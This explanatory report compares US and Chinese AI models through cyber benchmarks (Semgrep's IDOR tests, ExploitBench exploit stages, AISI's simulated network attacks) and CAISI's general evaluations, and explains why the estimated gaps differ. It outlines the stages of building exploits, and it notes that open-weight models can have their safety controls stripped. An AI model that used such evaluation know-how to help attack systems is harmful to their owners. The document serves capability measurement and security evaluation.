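# Measuring the AI capability gap between countries when narrow tests and general tests disagree

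## What does "caught up" mean for a country's AI models?

The AI capability gap between two countries is the difference between what each country's best AI models can do. Nearly all published measurements of this gap compare the United States and China, and in 2026 they disagreed widely. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, described the gap as "effectively closed". In May, CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated it at about eight months. In December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put it at about three months. Sivesind's *Alert* (2026) recounted reports in June from security testers and journalists that a Chinese model had matched one of America's most restricted models, though only at finding software bugs.

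These estimates differ mainly because the researchers measured different things and described the results in the same few words. Timing cannot explain the disagreement. Stanford's finding that the gap had closed uses data from March, and CAISI published its estimate of an eight-month gap two months later.

### Models, benchmarks and the frontier

A model here is a large language model, a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces text or computer code. Its behaviour depends on numbers called parameters or weights, which the developer adjusts during training. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. A model is "open-weight" if its developer publishes the weights, so that anyone with enough hardware can download, run and alter it. Users can even remove its safety controls, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026)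 pointed out. Customers can use a closed model only through its developer's service.

Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, while most leading American ones do not, so comparisons of open-weight with closed models are often treated as comparisons of China with the United States. Raschka's three-month figure is one such comparison. But some open-weight models are American. In the same data, the best of these, Amazon's Ergo, trailed the closed leaders by about six months, twice as far as the best Chinese open-weight model.

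The main competitors at the top in the US are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). China has more competitors, including DeepSeek, which grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, Z.ai (GLM), which came out of Tsinghua University, Moonshot (Kimi) and the technology group Alibaba (Qwen). Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, including a food-delivery business.

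All of these developers publish test results for their own models, and several outside organizations also run tests. CAISI runs them for the US government, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) runs them for the British government. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI progress, and Artificial Analysis is a company that scores new models as they come out. Arena runs a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one.

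Most of this testing relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA Diamond, for instance, consists of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions written by experts, and the score is the percentage a model answers correctly. In PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and the score is the share of hidden checks the new version passes. Both are narrow tests, meaning each covers one skill.

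A frontier model is more capable, on a stated measure, than any model released before it in a given country or in the world. A model can therefore be at its own country's frontier without being at the world's. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, every model at the world frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. China had its own series of frontier models throughout that period, some months behind.

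### Four claims in one phrase

"Caught up" can mean at least four things. A country's model may match the leading model on one test, across one domain such as cybersecurity, or on general tasks, meaning the wide range of work people give to models. The country may also be able to use as much AI capability at scale as its rival. A tie on one test is the easiest to show, but it doesn't establish any of the broader claims.

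In the June reports, for example, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as leading American models on bug-finding tests, and the comparison that made headlines was with Claude Mythos, a model to which Anthropic restricts access. But finding a bug is only one part of attacking or defending a computer system. An attacker also has to turn the bug into a working exploit and get it past the system's defences. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* concluded that the results made GLM-5.2 a serious tool for analysing vulnerabilities but did not prove that it matched Mythos in creating exploits or carrying out an attack from start to finish. On the broader set of cyber tests in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and well below the strongest closed American models.

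A model's standing in one domain is an equally poor guide to its standing on general tasks. In the same assessment, GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The same tester therefore put the same model about four months behind in cybersecurity and about six months behind overall. The gap varied far more between individual tests. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and the American model Mythos Preview scored 92.9%, a difference within the margin of error. On PortBench, Mythos Preview scored nearly twice as high, with 80.1% against 41.7%.

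Kimi K3 set off the same argument in July, this time over a whole domain. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models in Arena's test of front-end coding, the building of the visible part of websites. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, then examined the 35 benchmarks Moonshot had chosen to publish. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, but 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work (tasks in which a model acts through tools over many steps), and none tested cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. scaling01 accepted that Kimi K3 was comparable to the American frontier in coding but estimated, from early results, that it was about five months behind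 in general ability.

This can happen because developers choose which skills to train hardest, so coding can improve a great deal while mathematics lags. Two models can also tie on average even though each beats the other soundly on particular tests. For a country, the different strengths can come from different companies. Gul suggests that China may never have one company that beats the American leaders on everything, and may instead have many that each lead at something, as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has tried to do with its video generator Seedance. Such a country could match the leaders in several domains without having any one model that matches them on general tasks.

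How much work a country gets out of its AI models depends on its chips as well as on the models themselves. Every answer takes computing time, so the stock of chips limits how many copies of a model can run at once and how fast they work. China could therefore match the US on every benchmark and still get less work out of its models. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. A large gap in spending lies behind such shortages. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Microsoft had spent roughly $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone.

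Open weights complicate this, since a company in Japan or California can run a Chinese model on its own machines. Chan also reported that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) gave China "the edge in pricing and deployment". Which country leads on deployment therefore depends on the measure, since the United States has much more computing capacity but Chinese models have more downloads. A model can also be widely used without matching the best in ability. The technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW that for 98% of customers a difference of one or two per cent is not worth paying ten to twenty times more.

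### Points, odds and months

Even after analysts settle which claim is at issue, they express the gap in three units: score points, odds of success and months.

Score points are the simplest measure of a gap to read off but the hardest to interpret. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted that in October 2026 Artificial Analysis gave Moonshot's next flagship a score of 55, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and two ahead of three other American flagships. In December, Raschka used another index from the same company, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and the leader, by then Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The 31-point gap on the second index is not ten times as large as the three-point gap on the first, because the scales differ. Interpreting either gap requires working out how much capability a point represents.

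A lead in points multiplies a model's odds of success. The odds are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, so a model that solves a task 50% of the time has odds of 1 to 1, and one that solves it 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess ratings, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, and a lead of D points multiplies them by 10^(D/400).

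Suppose a model solves some task half the time. A model rated 400 points higher has 10 to 1 odds of solving it, so it succeeds ten times in eleven, or about 91% of the time. With a 200-point lead, the odds are the square root of ten, or about 3.2 to 1, and the success rate is about 76%.

CAISI uses a scale of this kind. In its May evaluation it rated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, at 800. The 460-point difference implies that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high as DeepSeek's. GPT-5.5 is therefore predicted to succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, and 99.6% of the time on one that DeepSeek's model solves 95% of the time. A raw difference in percentages can mislead because the same gap in ability produces a difference of 43 percentage points in the first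 case and fewer than five in the second.

Arena's ratings look similar and also follow the Elo pattern, but they give the odds of winning a vote on which answer people prefer. A 100-point lead on Arena is therefore not equivalent to a 100-point lead at CAISI, where the ratings depend on which model completes the task.

Newspapers usually report the gap in months. The figure is usually a backward-looking lag, which is how long ago the leader had the ability that the follower has now. CAISI put DeepSeek about eight months behind because its model performed much like GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. A forward-looking lag is a forecast of how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, and it can be considerably longer or shorter. CAISI was not predicting that China would draw level in eight months, though "eight months behind" is often read that way.

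### National AI indexes measure something else

Some published gaps between countries only partly measure their AI models. National AI indexes rate a country's whole AI sector, including its investment, research papers, workforce and laws. *Quantifying the AI Gap* (Li and Yin, 2025) scored the United States at 68.1 and China at 59.4 on an index with seven dimensions. Li and Yin put each indicator on a common scale using fixed high and low reference values, then weighted the dimensions using both expert judgement and data. Their results, in weighted points, were as follows.

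| Dimension | Weight | United States | China | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 20% | 11.3 | 10.3 | 1.0 |
| Industry and economy | 20% | 14.8 | 11.2 | 3.6 |
| Technical performance | 15% | 12.9 | 10.0 | 2.9 |
| Education and talent | 15% | 9.0 | 8.7 | 0.3 |
| AI for science | 10% | 7.2 | 6.9 | 0.2 |
| Policy and governance | 10% | 8.9 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Social impact | 10% | 4.1 | 7.0 | −2.9 |

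Technical performance, which covers the abilities of frontier models, carries 15% of the weight and accounts for about a third of the American lead. Policy and governance accounts for more. China's advantage in social impact, which reflects how widely its population uses and accepts AI, almost exactly offsets the American advantage in technical performance.

An index like this may help a ministry see where its AI sector is weak, but it is close to useless for telling whether one country's models have caught up with another's. If Chinese models had matched American ones on technical performance and nothing else had changed, the index would still have shown the United States ahead by nearly six points. China could also have closed the whole 8.7-point gap through investment and legislation, without any improvement in its models.

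## What do bug-finding and other cyber tests show?

The claim that China had caught up in cybersecurity emerged over about ten days. On 22 June 2026 the security company Semgrep published a test in which GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's Claude at finding one kind of bug. The Wall Street Journal then reported that security researchers had found the Chinese model on par with Mythos in some bug-finding scenarios, though still behind in other areas. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026) relayed the Journal's story but included the word "some" only in its text, not in its headline. By 1 July Sivesind was writing that Semgrep's benchmark and the Journal's reporting had "converged on the same headline".

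Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) mentions Mythos only in its title. Semgrep did not test the model, so the results cannot support a headline about it. The American models in the results are Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Nemotron, a smaller open-weight model.

The researchers in the Journal's story found that with additional prompting both Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 could match Mythos at finding bugs, according to ChinaTechNews. ChinaTechNews did not report scores, how much prompting the two models needed, or whether Mythos had the same help. Opus 4.8 is far behind Mythos on harder cyber tests, so a test on which they tie is probably too easy, or too heavily assisted, to separate strong models. If so, GLM-5.2's tie on the same test is weak evidence that it is close to Mythos.

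Axios also cited an evaluation by the company Graphistry in which GLM-5.2 performed on par with leading US models at investigating security incidents. Of all these results, Semgrep's has the easiest method to check.

### Semgrep's test of one kind of bug

Semgrep tested models on finding insecure direct object references (IDORs), bugs in which a web application fetches a record by its number without checking that the person asking is allowed to see it, so one user can read another's data. IDORs are common and hard to detect automatically, because the code is missing a check and contains no dangerous command to search for. Semgrep had the models search the same real open-source applications and compared each model's reports with a list of IDORs it already knew were there.

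It scored the reports by F1, which combines two simpler measures. Precision is the share of reported bugs that are real. Recall is the share of real bugs that the model reported. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an application contains 50 real bugs and a model reports 10, of which 8 are real. Its precision is 80% (8 of 10) and its recall is 16% (8 of 50). The ordinary average of the two is 48%, but F1 is only 27% because it is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower figure. A model therefore can't score well by reporting only the one bug it is sure of, or by reporting everything.

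Very different tools can have the same F1, however. A model that reported 70 bugs in that application, 16 of them real, would also score 27%. It would have found twice as many real bugs but raised 54 false alarms instead of two. Which tool is better depends on whether missed bugs or hours wasted on false alarms are the bigger problem.

Semgrep's June results included the following.

| Model | Software around the model | F1 |
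|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Semgrep's own system | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Semgrep's own system | 53% |
| GLM-5.2 | Simple loop and a prompt | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.8/4.7 | Claude Code | 28% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | Simple loop and a prompt | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex (presumed) | 20% |
| DeepSeek V4 | Simple loop and a prompt | 17% |

Semgrep's text gives Claude Code a single score of 32%, about midway between the two Claude Code rows. GLM-5.2 therefore led Claude by two, seven or eleven points, depending on which Claude score is used. The other Chinese models were well behind both. Semgrep concluded only that one open-weight model had caught up "on this task, under these conditions".

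The scaffold, shown in the middle column, affects the score more than the choice of model. A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools and prompts and runs it in a loop. Semgrep's scaffold first lists the places where an application accepts requests, then directs the model to each one. With this help, GPT-5.5's score rose from 20% to 61% and Opus 4.8's from 28% to 53%. Each gain is more than twice GLM-5.2's largest lead over Claude.

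GLM-5.2 and Claude also ran in different scaffolds. Claude worked inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, while GLM-5.2 worked in a bare loop. That makes GLM-5.2's score more impressive in one respect, since Claude Code is a finished product, but it also means nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the models. The results table marks GPT-5.5's scaffold as an assumption. Semgrep warned readers not to treat the results as a like-for-like comparison of model ability.

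Another security company, SRLabs, reports similar evidence in *Beyond Fable*. A small open-weight Qwen model running on a laptop produced about as many findings as Claude Opus 4.6 on two applications, but only with the right scaffolding. A count of findings is a looser measure than F1, but if a model that fits on a laptop can come close to a frontier model on a bug-finding exercise, doing well on such an exercise is poor evidence that a model is at the frontier.

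### The same test, run again

Semgrep said its June result came from one run of one task on one dataset. It has since published two follow-ups that change how much weight the result deserves.

Semgrep's more recent *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026) repeated the IDOR benchmark in August. GLM-5.2 scored 26.8%, down from 39%, although its published weights had not changed. Its precision was 82.6% and its recall 16.0%, meaning that most of the bugs it reported were real but it missed about five in six. Opus 4.8 scored 23.6% and Opus 4.7 scored 36.4%.

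GLM-5.2 beat Opus 4.8 again in August, so that part of the June claim held up. But its score changed by twelve points between runs, more than its lead over any Claude model in June. Semgrep acknowledged that results vary from run to run and said it would repeat the August test with several trials. Newer American models were also well ahead by then. Claude Opus 5 scored 65.6%, while Kimi K3, the best Chinese model in the August results, scored 36.9%.

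The other follow-up, Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (July 2026), tested whether the models were reasoning about the code or recognising familiar patterns. Semgrep had five models each scan the most difficult of its applications, which contained 27 known IDORs, five times. When it fixed the bugs the models had reported and scanned again, the reports disappeared, as they should if a model has understood the flaw. The models also didn't flag safe code that looked similar to a bug, and most of their findings remained when Semgrep renamed everything in the program. GLM-5.2's June score therefore did not come from merely recognising familiar patterns.

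The audit also showed why the models had scored so similarly. All five found the same four easy bugs and missed the same 19, so only the remaining four bugs separated them. In a single scan, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and the American model Opus 4.8 each found about 14% of the bugs. Their similar scores are better explained by both missing the same hard bugs than by equal ability. Semgrep's own scanner recovered only two of the 19, so the test contained almost no bugs of medium difficulty on which a stronger model could pull ahead.

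Over five runs, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 found 22% of the bugs at least once and Opus 4.8 found 15%, but GLM-5.2 was much less consistent. On Semgrep's stability measure, where 1 means a model reports the same bugs every time, GLM-5.2 scored 0.63 and Opus 4.8 scored 0.95. A team that can scan its code five times and check the extra reports might prefer GLM-5.2. With a single scan, either model would find about the same number of bugs, but Opus 4.8's results would be more predictable.

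The result did not carry over well to another kind of bug. Semgrep also tested GLM-5.2 on server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests for them. In the same application, the share of known bugs it found across repeated scans fell from 22% for the first kind of bug to 5.6% for this one. Semgrep gave no figures for American models on request forgery, so the drop doesn't measure the gap between the countries. It does show that a model's score on one kind of bug may not indicate how well it finds others.

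### A Chinese company's claim for its own tool

360 Security Technology, a large Beijing security company, separately claimed to have matched Mythos. On 24 June it unveiled Tulongfeng, a tool that searches software for vulnerabilities. The company said that Tulongfeng had found 3,432 vulnerabilities and that Chinese authorities had confirmed 105 of them (Quartz, 2026). Reuters could not verify either number. Earlier in the year, according to SecurityWeek, the company said an AI system had helped find nearly 1,000 vulnerabilities, over 50 of them high-severity.

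Even if 360's figures are all accurate, they do not allow a comparison with Mythos. A count of vulnerabilities depends on how much software the company searched, for how long, and what it counted. Recall, the share of existing bugs that were found, can't be calculated because nobody knows how many bugs the software contained. Precision, the share of reported bugs that are real, can't be calculated either, because 360 did not say how many bugs the authorities had examined beyond the 105 confirmed ones, which are 3% of the total. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* pointed out that outsiders can't check the claim without independent tests.

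Quartz quoted 360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, as saying that China's models still had a gap of 20% to 30% in "base capability". He argued that 360 could make up the difference by combining several models with its own security knowledge and automated tools. Semgrep's results make that plausible, since a good scaffold more than doubled GPT-5.5's score. But his claim is about a company's product rather than China's models, and a fair comparison would give Mythos an equally good scaffold. Jie Tang, who founded Z.ai, also thought China had yet to match Mythos. The Decoder reported that he expected a Chinese model of its class before the first quarter of 2027.

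### From finding a bug to exploiting it

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far a model gets from a known bug towards a working exploit. It uses 41 bugs in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. V8 is a hard target, with several layers of defence, and Lee and Brumley left them all on.

For each bug, the model receives a description, the vulnerable program and the developers' repair, so it does not have to find the bug itself. It then has up to 300 turns to build the most powerful exploit it can. A turn is one round of thinking plus one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley limited turns because limits on time or money would have penalised models whose providers were slow or expensive.

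ExploitBench scores models on 16 checkpoints in five stages, whereas many earlier benchmarks gave a pass or a fail, often for making the program crash. The model has to reach the faulty code, trigger the bug, gain some control over memory inside V8's protective barrier, get outside that barrier, and finally take control of the program. The highest checkpoint is arbitrary code execution, the ability to run whatever code the attacker likes. Automatic checks decide whether a model has reached each checkpoint, using secret values that change every time so that a model gets no credit for merely claiming success.

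Lee and Brumley tested nine models in the spring, before Z.ai released GLM-5.2. These are the results for five of them. A stage counts as reached if the model got to it in any of three attempts.

| Model | Reached the code | Triggered the bug | Control inside the barrier | Got outside it | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
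| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kimi K2.6 matched Mythos Preview on the first stage, where both scored 41 out of 41, and matched GPT-5.5 on the last, where both scored zero. A benchmark that scored only one of these stages would have missed the gap between Kimi K2.6 and one of the other two models. The middle stages separate all three clearly. Mythos Preview triggered 37 bugs and gained control of memory with 35 of them. GPT-5.5 triggered 27 and gained control with about half, while Kimi K2.6 triggered 16 and gained control with none.

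The 300-turn limit was not the main obstacle for the weaker models. Lee and Brumley found that these models stopped making progress with widely varying amounts of their budget left. Mythos Preview usually completed a full exploit between turns 110 and 200, so 300 turns were enough for a complete attack.

CAISI ran its own version of ExploitBench on GLM-5.2 in July. The score is the percentage of checkpoints a model reaches across all 41 bugs. CAISI also used CTF-Archive, which draws on 285 difficult "capture the flag" problems, security puzzles in which a solver breaks into a small system to retrieve hidden text.

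| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |

GLM-5.2 came last on both the puzzles and the exploits. It reached about four-fifths of Opus 4.8's score on the puzzles and a little over half on the exploits, though it had beaten Opus 4.8 at finding IDORs two weeks earlier.

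Even that comparison makes GLM-5.2 look too strong. Two of the 16 checkpoints only require the model to run the faulty code, which it can do largely by reading the repair it is given. A model that did only this for every bug would score 12.5%, assuming that all 16 checkpoints apply to each bug. Nearly every model in Lee and Brumley's test got that far. GLM-5.2 scored about 9 points above this floor and Mythos Preview about 45, a ratio of five to one, compared with less than three to one for the published scores.

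The American model GPT-5.5 also ties with Mythos Preview on shorter tasks but trails it in exploit development, so this pattern is not unique to Chinese models. The two were within the margin of error of each other on CTF-Archive, while Mythos Preview was more than 16 points ahead on ExploitBench. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports scores of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview on the hardest of the short cyber tasks that Britain's AISI uses.

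### Kimi K3, and two scores for GLM-5.2

Two weeks after CAISI's report, the American and British institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, which had replaced GLM-5.2 as the most capable Chinese model. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24% (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The leading American models, which the institutes did not name, averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 bugs, while the American models achieved it on an average of 20. GLM-5.2 had not achieved it either, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

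GLM-5.2 has two scores on the same benchmark, 21.4% in CAISI's report and 24.4% in the joint one. Neither report explains the difference, which could be due to chance, but that is not very likely. CAISI's score has a standard error of 0.9 points, and if the joint report's score is about as precise, chance alone would produce a gap of at least three points about one time in fifty.

A change in the test conditions is a more likely explanation. CAISI had rebuilt ExploitBench in its own testing software and switched on an option that sends the model reminders, such as to submit its work or to continue when it stops early. The joint report does not specify these settings. Lee and Brumley had found that such reminders can raise or lower a model's results substantially. With them, GPT-5.5 gained control of memory inside the barrier on 22 bugs instead of 13, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on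 8 instead of 16. The number of attempts, and whether testers average the results or take the best, can also change a score by a few points.

The three-point difference between GLM-5.2's scores in the two reports doesn't change the ranking, but it is a reason to compare scores only within one report. Kimi K3's improvement over GLM-5.2 is 8 points in the joint report, but would be 11 using GLM-5.2's score from the earlier one. The American figures need even more care when compared across reports. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% in CAISI's report, while the unnamed American leaders averaged 76.2% in the joint one, most likely because the institutes had newer models to test. As a result, GLM-5.2's distance from the best American result grew from 36 points to 52 in two weeks, even though its own score went up.

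Kimi K3's weak result was surprising given its strong coding scores. The Decoder suggested that the model's training data might explain it. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model, and Anthropic blocks requests for advanced offensive cyber work, so those outputs would contain a lot of good programming and very few exploits. The accusation is unproven, and other explanations also fit, such as Moonshot having put less effort into cyber training. Uren's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* cited an independent evaluation of an earlier model, Kimi 2.5, released in January, which found it competitive on structured cyber tasks but weaker at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities.

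### Short tasks and a whole network

ExploitBench tests models on one bug at a time in one program. AISI tests a broader range of cyber skills in two ways, which give different results for the same model.

The first consists of 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), cryptography or attacking websites. AISI sorts them into four levels. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, and the hardest suit experts with over ten years in the field. Only eight tasks are at expert level. A model gets five attempts at each task. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about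 five months behind.

For the other design, AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 computers. A model starts with access to one part of the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model gets ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt (a token is a word or a fragment of one). GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier.

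So on AISI's evidence, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on a long one. The extra lag came from the later steps of the long task. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 using slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, but then it stalled while Opus 4.6 went on.

AISI could not tell from the record of GLM-5.2's progress whether the model stalled because it lacked the security skill for the next step or because it could not keep a long plan going. If planning was the problem, part of the seven-month gap comes from a general weakness rather than a lack of security skill. AISI also regarded the network result as weaker evidence than the short-task results, because it has only a few such networks. It said it had probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it had made no special effort to get the best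 performance out of them.

UK AISI / CAISI reported that, on the same network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed all the steps in one of its ten attempts, while the best American models did so in six or seven out of ten.

One complete attempt raised Kimi K3's average. It accounts for 32 of the model's 170 steps, and the other nine attempts averaged just over 15. The steps also differ in difficulty, as GLM-5.2's sudden stop at step 11 suggests. Kimi K3's average of 17 steps is 60% of the American models' 28.5, but that doesn't mean it had 60% of their ability. The rate of complete attacks is easier to interpret, but ten attempts are too few to estimate it precisely.

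The simulation is also easier than a real company network. Nobody is defending it, setting off an alarm has no consequences, and its designers built in a route to the end. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own if someone gave it initial access. This capability is serious, but it was no longer unusual in July because four closed models available to the public had already completed the network.

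AISI's gap of four to seven months also depends on when the American models improved. GLM-5.2 matched models from February at best. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps. A model that matched February's models in June could therefore be close to making a similar advance or still far from it.

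### What a tie in detection is worth

A tie at finding bugs matters a lot to someone defending software. A developer who learns of a missing check can add it without building an exploit, so skill in the later stages matters less. If GLM-5.2 finds as many IDORs as Opus 4.8 and does so for $0.17 per bug, the figure Semgrep gave in June, a company has good reason to use it. Most of the company's IDORs would probably still go undetected with either country's model.

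A tie in bug-finding is less useful to an attacker, though how much less depends on the attacker's skill. An expert can take a bug a model has found and do the remaining work himself. Uren argued that open-weight models were already speeding up experts' work, even if nobody could simply order one to carry out a fully automated campaign. An attacker without those skills needs the model to do the rest, so the exploit and network results are the relevant ones for him.

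A model doesn't have to be good at finding bugs before it can exploit them. ExploitBench gives the model the bug, so a model could do well there and still be poor at searching unfamiliar code. A proper test of the June claim would give GLM-5.2 and Mythos the same unfamiliar programs, scaffold and budget, and would count both the bugs they found and the false alarms. Neither Semgrep nor the two government institutes ran that comparison. Their results don't support a general tie in cybersecurity, and the tie at finding IDORs was with Claude Opus, a weaker model than Mythos.

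Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, showed the same pattern in August. According to the company's own figures, reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it beat the leading public American models on CyberGym, which requires only reproducing a known bug, but trailed two of them on ExploitBench. The security firm Irregular later tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, which was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model but still behind the leading models.

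## How large is the gap on general tasks?

The most detailed measurements of the general gap come from CAISI, which put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in May 2026 and GLM-5.2 about six months behind in July. The gap varied widely by task, with the Chinese models scoring within a few points of most leading American models on mathematics and science questions but little more than half as high on rewriting whole programs and solving unfamiliar puzzles.

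### DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks

In April, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It had committed to the benchmarks beforehand, so it could not later drop one on which the Chinese model did well. Two of them, PortBench and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, were held-out benchmarks, whose tasks are not public, so developers should not be able to train on them. ARC-AGI-2 is a collection of puzzles in which a model must work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case.

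| Benchmark | Domain | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% | 0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% | 3 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% | 3 |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79% | 72% | 74% | 5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 91% | 90% | 6 |
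| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81% | 79% | 74% | 7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% | 33 |
| PortBench | Software | 78% | 60% | 44% | 34 |
| CTF-Archive | Cybersecurity | 71% | 46% | 32% | 39 |
| Overall rating | All five | 1260 | 999 | 800 | 460 |

GPT-5.5's lead was seven points or less on six benchmarks and at least 33 points on the other three. The three mathematics tests use problems like those in school competitions, and in SWE-Bench Verified, models fix reported bugs in well-known open-source software. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score on CTF-Archive from a sample of the problems, so that figure is less certain than the rest.

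DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, but by only one to five points. It trailed by 14 to 17 points on the three benchmarks at the bottom of the table, so counting wins would give a poor idea of the gap. CAISI fitted an overall rating to results on individual tasks, and DeepSeek's rating is 199 points lower than Opus 4.6's. This means Opus 4.6 has about three times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task.

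On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, its model was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's suite, the closest match was GPT-5, which was eight months old. The model's estimated lag was therefore about six months longer on CAISI's suite, largely because the tests were different.

CAISI (2025) had found a similar pattern when it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the previous November. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, Kimi scored 89.3% and GPT-5 scored 89.8%. Kimi also beat GPT-5 on one set of competition mathematics problems, 93.1% to 91.8%. But on Cybench, a set of security puzzles that a model attempts using tools, GPT-5 scored 73.5% and Kimi scored 40.0%.

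### Two lags for GLM-5.2

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lags by about six months overall and four months in cybersecurity. The overall lag comes from matching it to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and the cyber lag from matching it to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, between 5.5 and 6.5 months after GPT-5.2 and between 3.5 and 4.5 months after Opus 4.6, so the cyber lag is shorter whatever the exact release dates. AISI's figure for short cyber tasks, reported as 4.3 months in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), falls within the shorter range.

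The lag outside cybersecurity is probably a little longer than six months, because CAISI's overall estimate includes the cyber tests, on which GLM-5.2 did relatively well. The estimates are coarse, though, because CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to individual models, which come out weeks or months apart.

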